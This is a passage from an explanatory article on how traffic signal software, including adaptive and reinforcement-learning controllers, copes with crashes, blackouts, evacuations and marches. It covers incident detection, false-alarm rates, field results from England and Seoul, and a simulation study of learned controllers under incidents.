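# Emergencies, demonstrations and other abrupt events in AI-driven urban traffic control

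## How software controls city traffic, and what an abrupt event changes

Urban traffic control is the management of vehicles and pedestrians on city streets, mostly with traffic signals. Cities have used computers for this for more than half a century. The software increasingly adjusts signals by itself from live data, searches the same data for crashes and congestion, and clears routes for ambulances and fire engines. Engineers tune it on ordinary traffic or train it in simulations of ordinary traffic. A serious crash, power cut, evacuation or protest march can close streets, make drivers change their routes, and cause detectors to fail or give misleading readings. Signal timings that reduce delays on a normal day can then leave an ambulance stuck behind a queue.

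### The junction and its equipment

A junction cannot give green to everybody at once, so engineers sort its traffic movements into phases, which are sets of movements that get green together. PIARC's *Traffic Control*, part of an online guide from the World Road Association, gives a usual range from two phases at a plain crossroads (north–south and east–west) to eight at a busy four-way junction with heavy turning traffic. One full run through the phases is a cycle. Engineers can change the length of the cycle, the green time for each phase, and the offset, which is the lag between the start of the cycle at one junction and at the next. A good offset lets a group of cars meet one green after another.

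Detectors supply the data. The most traditional is a loop of wire under the road that responds to the metal in vehicles above it, so it does not detect a crowd on foot. Cities also use cameras, radar and, more recently, position data from buses and navigation services.

A controller in a roadside cabinet switches the traffic lights. It also enforces limits that the timing software cannot override: a minimum green, a yellow, a short all-red interval for the junction to clear, and a ban on conflicting greens. A bad choice by the software therefore rarely sends two streams of cars into each other, but it wastes green time and lengthens queues. Data links connect many cabinets to a traffic management centre, where staff watch the road network and can change signals, signs and diversions.

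### From timetables to learned controllers

Fixed-time control runs preset signal plans regardless of current traffic. Engineers work out the plans from historical counts and schedule them by hour and day of the week. A somewhat more responsive system keeps a library of plans, compares detector data with stored traffic patterns, and runs the plan for the most similar pattern, even if the resemblance is poor.

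Vehicle-actuated control uses detectors at the junction to extend a green light while cars keep arriving, up to a maximum that the engineer sets. The British controller MOVA refines this method. According to PIARC, it extends a green in free-flowing traffic only if doing so brings a net benefit across the approaches, while in congestion it tries to maximise throughput for the whole junction.

In adaptive control, software recalculates the timings from live sensor data, usually for many junctions together. SCOOT, a British system from the early 1980s, uses detectors placed between junctions to build a profile of how flow varies over the cycle and estimate the queue at each stop line. It then adjusts cycle length, green times and offsets to minimise an index, typically the sum of average queue length and number of stops across the network. SCATS, which the road authority of New South Wales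 developed in the late 1970s, needs detectors only at the stop line. It adjusts the same settings to the volumes it counts there, working in groups of one to ten junctions and linking groups when traffic requires it.

Many adaptive systems make deliberately small changes. According to *ACS LITE*, a collection of vendors' descriptions published by National Academies Press, the American system ACS Lite leaves second-by-second decisions to ordinary actuated control. It adjusts green times and offsets as often as every five to ten minutes, and changes the offsets by only a few seconds. When a junction has more traffic than any division of green time could serve, ACS Lite protects the engineer's original timings. Once a phase passes 95% of its capacity (90% for the main road), the system does not hold it below its original share of green time. This limits the harm the software can do in unusual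 conditions, but it also pulls the junction back towards a plan designed for normal traffic.

Max-pressure control has no timetable and no central computer. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and beyond the junction. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace the rule to a 1992 method for routing data packets through radio networks, which other researchers adapted to traffic signals two decades later. At each decision the controller first computes a weight for every movement from a road *l* to a road *m*:

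w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σₚ r(m,p) · x(m,p)

Here x(l,m) is the number of cars waiting to go from *l* to *m*, x(m,p) is the number already on *m* and heading for the next road *p*, and r(m,p) is the share of traffic on *m* that turns into *p*. The pressure of a phase is then the sum over its movements,

P = Σ c(l,m) · w(l,m)

where c(l,m) is the saturation flow, the rate at which a waiting queue drains through a green light. The phase with the highest pressure gets the next green.

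Max-pressure control is attractive because it has been proven to keep queues from growing without limit whenever some sequence of signals could do so, and it needs no forecast of demand. But the proof assumes that queues take up no space, so a car can always enter the next road, and that the share of cars making each turn stays fixed. Neither assumption holds on a real street, and researchers have responded with versions that divide each queue by the space available for it or give more weight to cars near the junction.

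A reinforcement learning (RL) controller learns its choices by trial and error instead of using such a formula. It usually trains over thousands of simulated runs to maximise a numerical reward. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the time the current green has lasted, then picks one of eight permitted combinations of movements. Its reward is the negative of the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches. At one invented junction in the simulator SUMO, it cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. Some RL designs use pressure as their reward, but Al Asif and colleagues caution that the guarantee of max-pressure control does not automatically apply to a controller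 trained this way.

### What runs on real streets in 2026

Older methods are still the most widely used. Kwesiga and colleagues describe actuated control as the prevailing practice and SCOOT and SCATS as widely deployed. Max-pressure control has had few field trials. Al Asif and colleagues list one junction in Jerusalem, where travel time fell by about 4% against fixed-time control; seven junctions in India and Indonesia, where a related method cut delay on an approach by at most 12% to 30%; and a T-junction in Nesher, Israel, where queues were shorter than under actuated control. RL control is still mostly confined to simulation. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, call it "largely undeployed" in real urban networks, and Kwesiga and colleagues, a year later, still do not consider it ready for the field.

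Cities advertise a good deal of "AI" at their junctions, but most of it is adaptive control with better prediction and more data. In the Tees Valley in north-east England, a commercial system named FUSION runs 57 co-ordinated sites with 196 signals. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) reports 5,000 travel hours saved in a year at six monitored sites. This is the operator's own figure, and 2,780 of those hours come from a single junction. The saving averages a little over two hours per site per day, shared among all the drivers who passed. The Authority's earlier *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025) reports a more impressive result at one junction, where average daily delay fell by almost a third.

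The same region runs a digital twin, a live computer model of the road network that compares actual traffic with expected traffic. Highways News' *Tees Valley AI traffic twin helping to reduce delays* relays a reported 13.7% reduction in delay over six months. *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley*, from the vendor Aimsun, claims "full automation and no human involvement" for a system that detects disruptions and responds to them. But Aimsun also says the responses include signal plans that the software chooses from local playbooks, which people have approved and organised beforehand.

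Beijing automates more decisions. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes "AI traffic police" at 62 junctions in the Chaoyang district, where linked software agents diagnose problems, write new timings and send them to the signals. An automatic inspection runs every 15 to 20 minutes. The article reports that average delay fell by more than 15% at the main junctions and that stops on main roads fell by 25.2%. In the Haidian district, another system is live at 19 junctions, and speeds rose by about 21% at 13 of them, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The newspaper compares this system with signals whose timings never changed during the day, which is a weak baseline.

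Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reports a much-quoted forecast by a senior official of Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority that congestion will fall by at least 10%, with help from other projects. The work of connecting all the emirate's signals to its traffic management centre should finish early in 2027.

Even the measured results are of little use for judging performance in emergencies, because they are averages over months of operation or over routine traffic. A controller could fail badly for five hours a year without visibly changing such an average.

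### Distribution shift and its four forms

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tuned on and the conditions it now operates in. An out-of-distribution event pushes conditions outside the range that training or tuning covered. In traffic, such an event can change four things, which need different remedies.

An abrupt event can change demand, meaning how many vehicles arrive, where they come from and where they are going. Kwesiga and colleagues found that a controller trained on a single pattern of trips coped with similar new patterns but did worse on very different ones. A version trained on varied patterns outperformed actuated control even on unfamiliar ones. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) names unexpected demand as a key obstacle to deploying RL controllers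 on real roads, and its authors believe theirs is the first systematic attempt to measure this kind of robustness. Demand is the easiest of the four to prepare for, since a simulator can generate any number of trip patterns.

An event can also block a lane, so queues drain more slowly. Spillback, where a queue grows until it blocks the junction behind it, can stop them draining entirely. Drivers then reroute at different times, because some learn of the blockage from the radio, an app or a road sign, and others only when they see it. The turning shares in the max-pressure formula become outdated just as the side streets fill. Nguyen and colleagues consider incidents harder to simulate than a dead sensor or a surge in traffic because driver behaviour changes along with the traffic.

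Sensor data may change even when traffic does not. A power or network failure can cut off data from detectors. Engineers commonly wire loop detectors so that a fault registers as a waiting car, which keeps traffic on any approach from waiting indefinitely but also gives green to an empty road. Systems that rely on data from connected vehicles cannot detect a queue in a turning lane if none of the vehicles in it are connected.

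Finally, the event may change the goal. The reward in Kwesiga and colleagues' controller adds up the delay of every vehicle equally. Suppose a green light for an ambulance would save it 60 seconds but hold 30 cars for 20 seconds each. This would add 600 vehicle-seconds of delay and remove only 60, so the controller scores better by keeping the ambulance waiting. The data are correct, so more accurate sensors would not help. Strictly speaking, the problem is a wrong objective rather than a shift in the data, but it occurs during the same events. Cities deal with it by preemption, which interrupts normal signal operation to give the emergency vehicle the right of way. The reward also leaves out delays to pedestrians.

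### A blocked street in numbers

An invented example shows how these changes combine. Two one-way streets cross, and every car goes straight on, so each turning share is 1. Both approaches have the same saturation flow, the rate at which cars leave on green when the road ahead is clear, so it does not affect the comparison. The north approach has 40 cars waiting. The road beyond it is full of marchers, but the vehicle detectors there read 0 because they do not register people on foot. The east approach has 15 cars waiting and 5 on the road beyond it.

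| Approach | Cars waiting | Cars detected beyond | Pressure | Cars that can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| East | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Max-pressure control gives green to the north approach, where nobody can move. The 40 cars are still there at the next decision, so north gets green again. If three more cars a minute join each queue, both pressures rise together and the gap stays at 30. If drivers instead hear of the march and stop joining the north queue, east needs more than 45 waiting cars to get the green, assuming the 5 beyond remain, and that takes over ten minutes. Meanwhile, the green light signals drivers to proceed towards a crowd.

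Some versions divide each cycle's green time in proportion to pressure, with a minimum for every phase. With 80 seconds to divide, north gets 64 and east gets 16. At one car every two seconds, eight of the fifteen cars on the east approach get through. A fixed-time plan that splits the green equally would give east 40 seconds and clear its whole queue. Actuated control would probably keep north green as long as cars sat on the detector, up to its maximum. The cruder methods do better here because the wrong reading affects them less.

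The versions of max-pressure control that account for road space would not help either. One of those in the review by Al Asif and colleagues correctly gives a movement a weight of zero or less when the road beyond is full, but here the detectors register that road as empty. Using travel time or delay instead of queue length could make matters worse, because both keep rising for the stationary cars.

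The formula can account for the blockage if the north movement's saturation flow is corrected to zero. Since 40 multiplied by zero is zero, the controller would then choose east immediately. Controllers normally treat saturation flow as a constant. Al Asif and colleagues cite a 2015 method that estimates it continuously from recent traffic, which might detect the blockage after some delay. An officer at the junction, or an operator with a camera, could supply the correct value immediately. The mathematical guarantee doesn't help in the meantime, because no signal plan could keep the north queue bounded while cars continue to join it and none can leave.

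### Four kinds of event

Crashes, blackouts, evacuations and marches differ in which of the four changes they cause and how much warning they give. The table describes typical cases, and some events differ from them.

| Event | Demand | Road | Sensors | Goal | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Little change at first, then diverted drivers fill parallel streets | Blocked lanes, spillback | Mostly working, though a blocked queue resembles a busy one | Responders reach the scene | None |
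| Blackout | Depends on the hour; may surge as people head home | Dark signals, so each junction handles far fewer cars | Detectors, cameras and data links may all fail together | Safe crossing without signals | Usually none; hours or days before a forecast storm or planned shut-off |
| Evacuation | Very large and mostly in one direction | Closures, lanes that change direction | Working at first, but flow counts miss people who have not yet set out | Everyone leaves before the danger arrives | Minutes for a fast fire, days for a hurricane |
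| March | Falls on the route, rises around it | A closure that moves with the crowd | Vehicle detectors read the crowd as an empty road | Safety of people on foot, access for ambulances | Often days or weeks; little for a spontaneous protest |

Crashes are the smallest and most frequent of these events, and much of the simulation work on disruption deals with something like them. A blackout disables the controller as well as cutting off its data, so a better algorithm cannot help at a dark junction. Traffic there depends on the fallback mode, the simpler form of control that takes over. In an evacuation, the signals and sensors may all work as designed, but average delay becomes a poor measure of success because a plan that gets most people out quickly and strands one neighbourhood can still score well.

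How much warning engineers get of an event matters at least as much as how severe it is. If they know about a march a week ahead, they can write special timings, add them to the library of plans and put staff at the closed junctions, so the software does not need to recognise the event. A crash comes without warning, and the first sign of it in the traffic management centre may be a change in the readings from a few detectors, whose data is noisy even under normal conditions.

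## Detecting that something unusual has happened

A traffic management centre can learn of an unplanned event from road sensors, cameras, emergency calls, or the phones and vehicles of people nearby. These sources differ in coverage and speed, and a crash or power cut can disable or distort any of them. Software can search them all at once, but incidents are so rare among the millions of readings a city collects each day that even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

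### The sources of evidence

Loop detectors count vehicles and measure occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is above the loop. Many systems collect their readings every 20 or 30 seconds. Each loop covers only a few metres of road, so a crash between two loops does not affect the data until it changes the traffic at one of them. If a crash blocks a single lane 300 metres beyond a loop, one car joins the queue every six seconds, and each car takes up seven metres, the queue reaches the loop after a little over four minutes. A loop on the far side of the crash would detect the drop in traffic sooner, except at night, when an empty road is normal.

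Radar can detect a single stopped car before a queue forms. *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (Tyler, Simpson and Hoose, 2016) evaluates a trial on 13 km of the M25, the motorway around London. The system used 27 scanning radars about 500 metres apart and raised an alert once a vehicle had stood still for 12 seconds. It suppressed alerts when more than four vehicles within 100 metres of each other were moving below 20 mph, because a traffic jam would otherwise trigger it repeatedly. Traffic on a busy city street meets that condition at many red lights, so the method does not transfer easily from motorways to junctions.

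Video software follows vehicles from frame to frame and flags one that stays still, or a person walking where nobody should be. Unlike a loop detector, a camera can also show the cause, such as smoke or a fallen tree. But when an operator turns the camera towards an incident, it no longer covers its original spot. Glare, heavy rain and smoke also degrade the picture. Engineers must choose how long a vehicle has to stand still before the software flags it. If the limit is too short, the software flags vehicles waiting at red lights, but a longer limit delays the alarm.

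Emergency callers usually explain what has happened, and some traffic centres receive a feed from the dispatch system with the type of incident, its location and the time of the call. (Tracking the ambulance is a separate task, part of preemption.) An incident appears in the feed only after somebody has called and a dispatcher has entered the details, and callers often give vague locations. A large event brings many calls about the same thing, and a blackout can disable the phone masts that callers need.

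Navigation apps and connected vehicles provide data on streets that have no roadside equipment. In *Multisource Data Fusion for Real-Time and Accurate Traffic Incident Detection*, Stamatiadis, Gartner and colleagues (2023) used average speeds for each minute, which a data company calculates from the positions of vans, lorries, taxis and other vehicles. They also recommend using reports from users of the app Waze, both to confirm alarms and to find incidents in light traffic, when a blocked lane barely lowers the average speed. A closed street has no vehicles to send data. Providers often fill such gaps with historical averages, which can make traffic on the closed street appear normal.

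### The California algorithm, step by step

Engineers have worked on automatic incident detection since the 1970s. One of the oldest methods, the California algorithm, rests on the idea that a blockage makes traffic denser upstream (behind it) and thinner downstream (beyond it). It compares occupancy at two neighbouring detectors, and in its basic form applies three tests to each new pair of readings:

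1. Subtract downstream occupancy from upstream occupancy. The gap must exceed a first threshold.
2. Divide that gap by the upstream occupancy. The result must exceed a second threshold, so that a modest gap in heavy traffic does not count.
3. Calculate how far downstream occupancy has fallen, as a share of its value two intervals earlier. The fall must exceed a third threshold. This separates a sudden blockage from a permanent bottleneck, where the road beyond is always emptier.

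Suppose both detectors read 12% occupancy when a van breaks down between them. Upstream occupancy rises to 38% and downstream occupancy falls to 6%. The gap is now 32 percentage points, above the threshold of 10. It is 84% of the upstream value, above the threshold of 50%. Downstream occupancy has fallen by half, more than the threshold of 20%. Because all three thresholds are exceeded, the software raises an alarm.

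The street full of marchers in the earlier example would also pass them if traffic had been using the road beforehand. The readings that misled max-pressure control could therefore set off a useful alarm.

A red light creates this pattern too, with a queue behind the stop line and an empty road beyond. On a city street, engineers would therefore have to average the readings over whole signal cycles or compare them with the usual values for that time of day. Averaging over two 90-second cycles takes three minutes. The method also fails once spillback covers both detectors. If they read 70% and 66%, the four-point gap is too small to pass the first test, even though nothing is moving.

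Researchers have produced at least ten further versions, and PIARC considers versions 7 and 8 the most successful. Version 7 uses the level of downstream occupancy instead of its recent fall, and requires the signal to repeat. Version 8 also checks the downstream detector for stop-and-go waves, which travel backwards through traffic, and suppresses alarms for a while when it finds one.

### How a learned detector works

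An early method, used before learned detection, forecasts the next reading and raises an alarm if the forecast is badly wrong. PIARC describes a statistical method called ARIMA that predicts occupancy from the previous three intervals and calculates a range that should contain 95% of readings. Anything outside the range counts as an incident. But if the range is accurate, one normal reading in twenty falls outside it, which would cause far too many false alarms for a city.

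An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can apply a similar idea to many detectors at once. Engineers collect data from ordinary days and cut it into short windows, such as ten minutes of readings from twelve detectors. With a reading every 30 seconds, each window contains 240 numbers. The network compresses them into a much smaller set, perhaps eight, and then reconstructs the original 240 from that set. Training adjusts the network until its reconstructions of ordinary traffic are close to the real readings.

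Eight numbers cannot hold every detail, so the compressed version retains mainly the regular patterns, such as a group of cars passing one detector and then the next. A crash breaks those patterns and makes the reconstruction worse. The software measures the error as

E = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is an actual reading and x̂ᵢ is its reconstruction. An alarm follows when E exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that only one ordinary window in 10,000 exceeds it, but this rate holds only while ordinary traffic resembles the training data. A school holiday or a new bus lane could produce a week of false alarms.

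Stamatiadis and colleagues combined an autoencoder variant with a long short-term memory network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. They trained the model on records labelled as incidents or normal traffic, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. They also built a much simpler rule that raises an alarm when speed on a road segment falls below a threshold based on that segment's history. The learned model found more incidents in some cases, but it was hard to understand how it worked, whereas operators could adjust the rule from experience.

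None of these methods identifies the cause. Intertraffic's *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an opinion article, mentions a burst water main and an overturned trailer of pigs among the events that no training manual fully anticipates. Either could produce the same occupancy readings as a crash or a march, but a burst main needs a water company, a march may need the signals to hold traffic back for an hour, and a faulty detector needs only a repair. Someone therefore has to check a camera or speak to a person at the scene before choosing a response, unless the response is safe whatever the cause, such as lowering a speed limit.

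### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe a detector's performance:

- The detection rate is the share of real incidents that it finds.
- The false-alarm rate, as PIARC defines it, is the number of false detections divided by the total number of observations.
- Time to detect runs from the start of the event to the alarm.

A city that classifies readings from 500 sensors every 30 seconds makes 1.44 million decisions a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces 144 false alarms. If the city has 20 real incidents that day and the software catches 18, operators receive 162 alarms, of which only 11% are true. The vendor could still advertise a detection rate of 90% and an accuracy of over 99.9%.

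Larger networks produce more false alarms. London's signal system takes data from over 16,000 detectors, according to CiTTi Magazine's *How is artificial intelligence and data helping cities cut congestion* (2025). If software classified the data from each detector every 30 seconds with the same error rate, it would raise about 4,600 false alarms a day.

Operators care more about the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which is 89% in the 500-sensor example. This rate can be high even when the false-alarm rate is low, which explains why impressive research results can disappoint in a control room. The learned model in Massachusetts reached a detection rate of 91.7% with a false-alarm rate of 0.0069% on a busy part of Interstate 93 around Boston. That stretch has roughly 50 segments, each reporting a new average speed every minute, which adds up to about 72,000 readings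 a day. If the false-alarm rate applies to each reading and holds in continuous use, the model would raise about five false alarms a day, or 150 a month. The state's control room recorded only 24 significant events there in June 2021.

A test with a much higher share of crashes than real traffic can hide how often a system's alarms would be false in use. *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* (2025) reports a system that found 62 of 83 crashes using data from a small share of vehicles, with three false alarms in 491 cases without a crash. Its developers set the thresholds on summer data and applied them unchanged in winter, which makes the test more demanding. They report that 95.4% of alarms were true, but about one in seven test cases was a crash, a far higher share than on any real road. If crashes made up one case in a thousand, the same error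 rates would leave only about 11% of alarms true. The system also missed a vehicle that pulled onto the shoulder and caught fire, because the traffic beside it did not slow down.

### Waiting for confirmation

The usual remedy is to require more evidence, such as two positive readings in a row, before raising an alarm. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a stuck detector or a badly parked lorry is still there 30 seconds later. With independent errors, the 500-sensor city's false alarms would fall from 144 a day to about one every ten weeks. The table uses more cautious, illustrative assumptions that one false signal in ten persists and one real incident drops out. It also assumes that a phone call or app report confirms 12 of the 18 real incidents and coincides by chance with one false alarm.

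| Evidence required | False alarms a day | Incidents caught, of 20 | Alarms that are true | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 144 | 18 | 11% | None |
| Two readings in a row | 14 | 17 | 55% | 30 seconds |
| One reading and a human report | 1 | 12 | 92% | Until somebody reports it |

The second rule seems a good trade-off. Under the third, operators can trust nearly every alarm, but the software misses eight incidents and loses much of its speed advantage. It may be better to use the second source to rank the alarms, with confirmed ones at the top of the operator's screen and the others lower down until they clear or grow.

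Stamatiadis and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which algorithms that take longer to assess the data tend to find more incidents and raise fewer false alarms. Their speed rule detects incidents that disturb traffic for at least three consecutive minutes. In a 30-day test on recorded data, it found all 24 significant events, most of them well before the time in the control room's log. A three-minute delay matters little when clearing a broken-down car, but it is a long time for an ambulance already heading for the blocked street.

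A second source also has to be able to fail independently of the first. The Office of Rail and Road monitors England's main road network. Its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN* (2026) describes a power cut on the M25 in June 2025 that affected stopped-vehicle radar, queue detection, cameras, signs and signals along about 1.3 km of motorway for nearly 34 hours. In April 2025, a system fault had cut off almost all the network's cameras, and then the roadside emergency telephones. Requiring a camera to confirm each radar alert would not have helped in either case.

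Missing data can be useful evidence. If every detector in a district stops reporting within the same few seconds, a blackout or network failure is much more likely than a sudden absence of cars. But the software can detect this only if it records "no data" differently from zero vehicles.

### What happened in real control rooms

Most of the field evidence comes from motorways, where a stationary car is unusual. England has a fairly detailed public record. National Highways, which runs the network, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles on motorways without a hard shoulder, where a car that breaks down may have to stop in a traffic lane. Its testers take 24 hours of camera footage from each stretch, list every vehicle that stopped, and check whether the radar raised an alert for each one. They leave out vehicles queuing because of congestion or an incident, so the results do not cover the conditions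 that follow a crash on a busy road.

In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stops across 25 stretches, or 85%. 5% of alerts were false, and the average alert took 16.2 seconds. All three figures met the company's national targets, but six stretches fell below the 80% target for detection. One stretch of the M1 has been below that target for three years in a row, although ORR warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single site, because a day's footage may contain only a few dozen stops.

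Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reported that the system was detecting only 67.5% of stopped vehicles nationally. National Highways then changed the software and tested it on three stretches, where ORR reported detection rates of 91% to 97% and average detection times below ten seconds. The national figures for 2024 and 2025 show lower detection rates and longer detection times than those tests, though the mix of sites also changed. The tests evidently gave too optimistic a picture of how the system would perform across the whole network.

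According to ORR's latest report, 88% of the stopped vehicles that radar detected triggered an alert within 20 seconds. Highways Magazine had objected to this measure the year before because it leaves out the vehicles that the radar missed. With those included, the share falls to about 75%.

A correct alert does not always need an urgent response. In the M25 trial, operators received an average of 59 such alerts a day over 57 days in the winter of 2015–16, and 91.4% were true. More than half of the true alerts concerned vehicles that had pulled into emergency refuge areas, where drivers are supposed to stop. Only about five a day involved a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane.

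Operators responded to 53.4% of the alarms, and the system cleared the rest on its own. Many of the drivers had presumably moved off again, so an unanswered alarm was not always a mistake. But in just under 10% of incidents the system wrongly registered that the vehicle had left, and clearing an alarm for that reason can leave a stranded driver without help. Operators took 50 seconds on average to investigate and confirm an event. Tyler and colleagues recommended removing or reclassifying alerts from refuge areas, waiting longer before each alert, and giving the radar a different alarm sound from other systems. They also found that 11 of 294 roadside marker posts accounted for 72% of the false alarms with no visible source, so local adjustments may do more good than a better algorithm.

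Detection can be considerably faster. The radar was 16 minutes faster on average than detection in a sample of breakdowns in traffic lanes on another part of the M25. An American evaluation found a smaller advantage. USDOT's *Incident Identification System for Missouri's I-270 Corridor Reduced Incident Response Times* (2026) covers an 8.6-mile section of highway during reconstruction, with data from four months in each of 2022 and 2023. Alerts from software that used connected vehicles and other data came before the control room's own record of the event 45% of the time, and saved ten minutes on average. However, staff may have noticed events before they were logged, and the comparison doesn't show that help arrived ten minutes sooner. Between 66% and 98% of the video alerts were true in 2023, so the workload from false alerts varied a good deal.

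### Counting crowds in Seoul

Crowds need different sensors. Phone data can give a rough estimate of how many people are in an area, but it often cannot separate a packed alley from the half-empty square beside it, and an overloaded phone network can distort the count. Cameras offer finer detail. Software either picks out individual people or estimates density from the overall appearance of the image, which works better when bodies hide one another. (The same cameras can also watch demonstrators.)

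The important figure is the number of people per square metre. In an alley 4 metres wide and 40 metres long, 800 people stand at a density of five per square metre and have little control over their movement. Averaged over a district of 10,000 square metres, the same 800 people would look like an almost empty street. A system that reports only the district total can therefore miss the danger.

Seoul introduced automatic crowd counting after a crush killed 159 people in the nightlife district of Itaewon at Halloween in 2022. The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023) reports that software counts the people in view of a camera and alerts disaster-safety teams at the local ward office when it detects a large crowd. The city planned to have 909 cameras at 71 places by the end of 2023, according to the South China Morning Post, and rehearsed the response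 with about 150 volunteers. Such a drill can test whether the alert reaches the right people, but it can hardly test how accurately the software counts in a street with tens of thousands of visitors.

The system works in stages. Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* reports that when the crowd in Hongdae, another nightlife district, reached about twice its usual size, a public warning announced the "caution" stage. Asia Business Daily explains elsewhere that at the "severe" stage, loudspeakers broadcast instructions to pedestrians and the system automatically connects to the city's disaster control room, the police and the fire service. The Hongdae article's headline credits AI crowd management with preventing accidents, but 1,710 district staff, police officers and firefighters were also on duty, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed. Asia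 Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* (2025) reports that for Halloween 2025, Itaewon's district combined a four-stage system with 1,300 safety staff for an expected 130,000 visitors.

It remains unclear how accurate the counts are in a dangerously dense crowd. Smart City Korea's *AI based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), a promotional brochure for a video-monitoring product, claims 99.2% accuracy for people, but that figure is for searching stored video, which is a different task from measuring crowd density. If the true density is six people per square metre and the software misses one person in five because others block the view, it will report 4.8, and a warning set at five will not go off. Seoul later sought a contractor to develop a crowd-density map and safety index, which Asia Business Daily's *Prepare for Crowds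 and Vehicles at Festivals* describes as an effort to establish quantified standards. The city was apparently still working out its thresholds after the cameras had started counting.

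## How learned signal controllers perform when incidents occur

A signal controller keeps choosing phases in the minutes before anyone confirms an incident, and usually for some time afterwards. Researchers have tested how well learned controllers perform during this period almost entirely in simulation. The broadest test is the 2025 robustness study by Nguyen and colleagues, who built an open-source framework called T-REX. T-REX runs on the SUMO traffic simulator, blocks lanes at random, and changes how simulated drivers behave near the blockage.

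### How T-REX simulates an incident

The study uses five networks. One is an invented 4-by-4 grid of junctions, and the other four copy real streets in two German cities. The Cologne networks are a corridor of 3 junctions and a region of 8, and the Ingolstadt networks are a corridor of 7 and a region of 21. Each simulated run, or episode, covers an hour of traffic. In the incident version, T-REX puts stationary vehicles at two random spots per episode, blocking between one lane and the full width of the street. The blockages last about 34 minutes on average, in line with records of real incidents, and some outlast the episode.

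On each street, a simulated driver may learn of the blockage from the radio, an electronic sign, an online source or an unusual delay. T-REX combines the four chances as

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)(1 − P₄)

so a driver with a 20% chance from the radio, a 30% chance from an app and none from the other two has a 44% chance of finding out on that street. A driver who knows then takes another route with probability

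κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = 2.5g + 2.5s − 5

Here g measures how far the best onward route now differs from the usual one, and s is the relative saving in travel cost. The probability is below 1% when both are 0 and 50% when both are 1. Drivers who stay on the blocked street change lanes early, start braking at their stopping distance (about 63 metres at 50 km/h), and pass the blockage at 8 km/h.

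T-REX improves on most earlier tests of learned controllers, which left out rerouting, but its settings are largely assumptions. For example, the researchers set the share of drivers who listen to traffic radio at 70% and the share who follow online sources at 80%, and they acknowledge that they had no data on real drivers to check these figures. If drivers divert sooner than assumed, side streets fill faster and the queue behind the blockage is shorter, which could change the ranking of the controllers.

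### Four learned controllers and four simple ones

Nguyen and colleagues compare four RL methods:

- IDQN gives each junction its own neural network, which uses detailed lane data to estimate the long-run value of each possible phase.
- IPPO has the same layout, but it adjusts the probability of choosing each phase directly instead of estimating values.
- MPLight uses one network for all junctions and feeds it the same pressures that max-pressure control uses.
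- FMA2C adds a hierarchy, in which software "managers" set goals for the junctions in their region.

None of the controllers receives any message that an incident has happened. The simple controllers are fixed-time control, max-pressure control, a random choice of phase, and a "greedy" rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. The comparison leaves out actuated control, SCOOT and SCATS, so it does not show whether a learned controller would handle a crash better than any of these.

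The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the networks, without incidents and then with them. The learned controllers' figures are optimistic because they come from the best stretches of training.

| Controller | Grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
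| Max-pressure | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| IDQN | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| MPLight | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 99 → 107 | 285 → 307 |
| IPPO | 224 → 271 | 115 → 190 | 111 → 178 | 310 → 337 |
| FMA2C | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

No controller performs best everywhere. In the Ingolstadt region, incidents slow IDQN from 243 to 263 seconds, but it still beats fixed-time control, which slows from 295 to 309. In the Cologne corridor, MPLight slows from 111 to 179 seconds and fixed-time control from 76 to 117. Fixed-time control is faster there than all four learned controllers even on an ordinary day, so MPLight did not lose an advantage because of the incidents. The proportional slowdowns are fairly similar, at 61% for MPLight and 53% for fixed-time control.

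When incidents occur, the greedy rule performs best on the grid and in the Cologne region. The researchers attribute the grid result to its uniform layout, where simple rules are good enough, and expect learning to have more room to improve on them in irregular real networks. The Ingolstadt region fits this explanation, but the Cologne region does not, since its eight junctions are also real.

### Measuring the loss

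To compare methods, the study defines a Performance Degradation Index (PDI):

PDI = (I′ − I) / I

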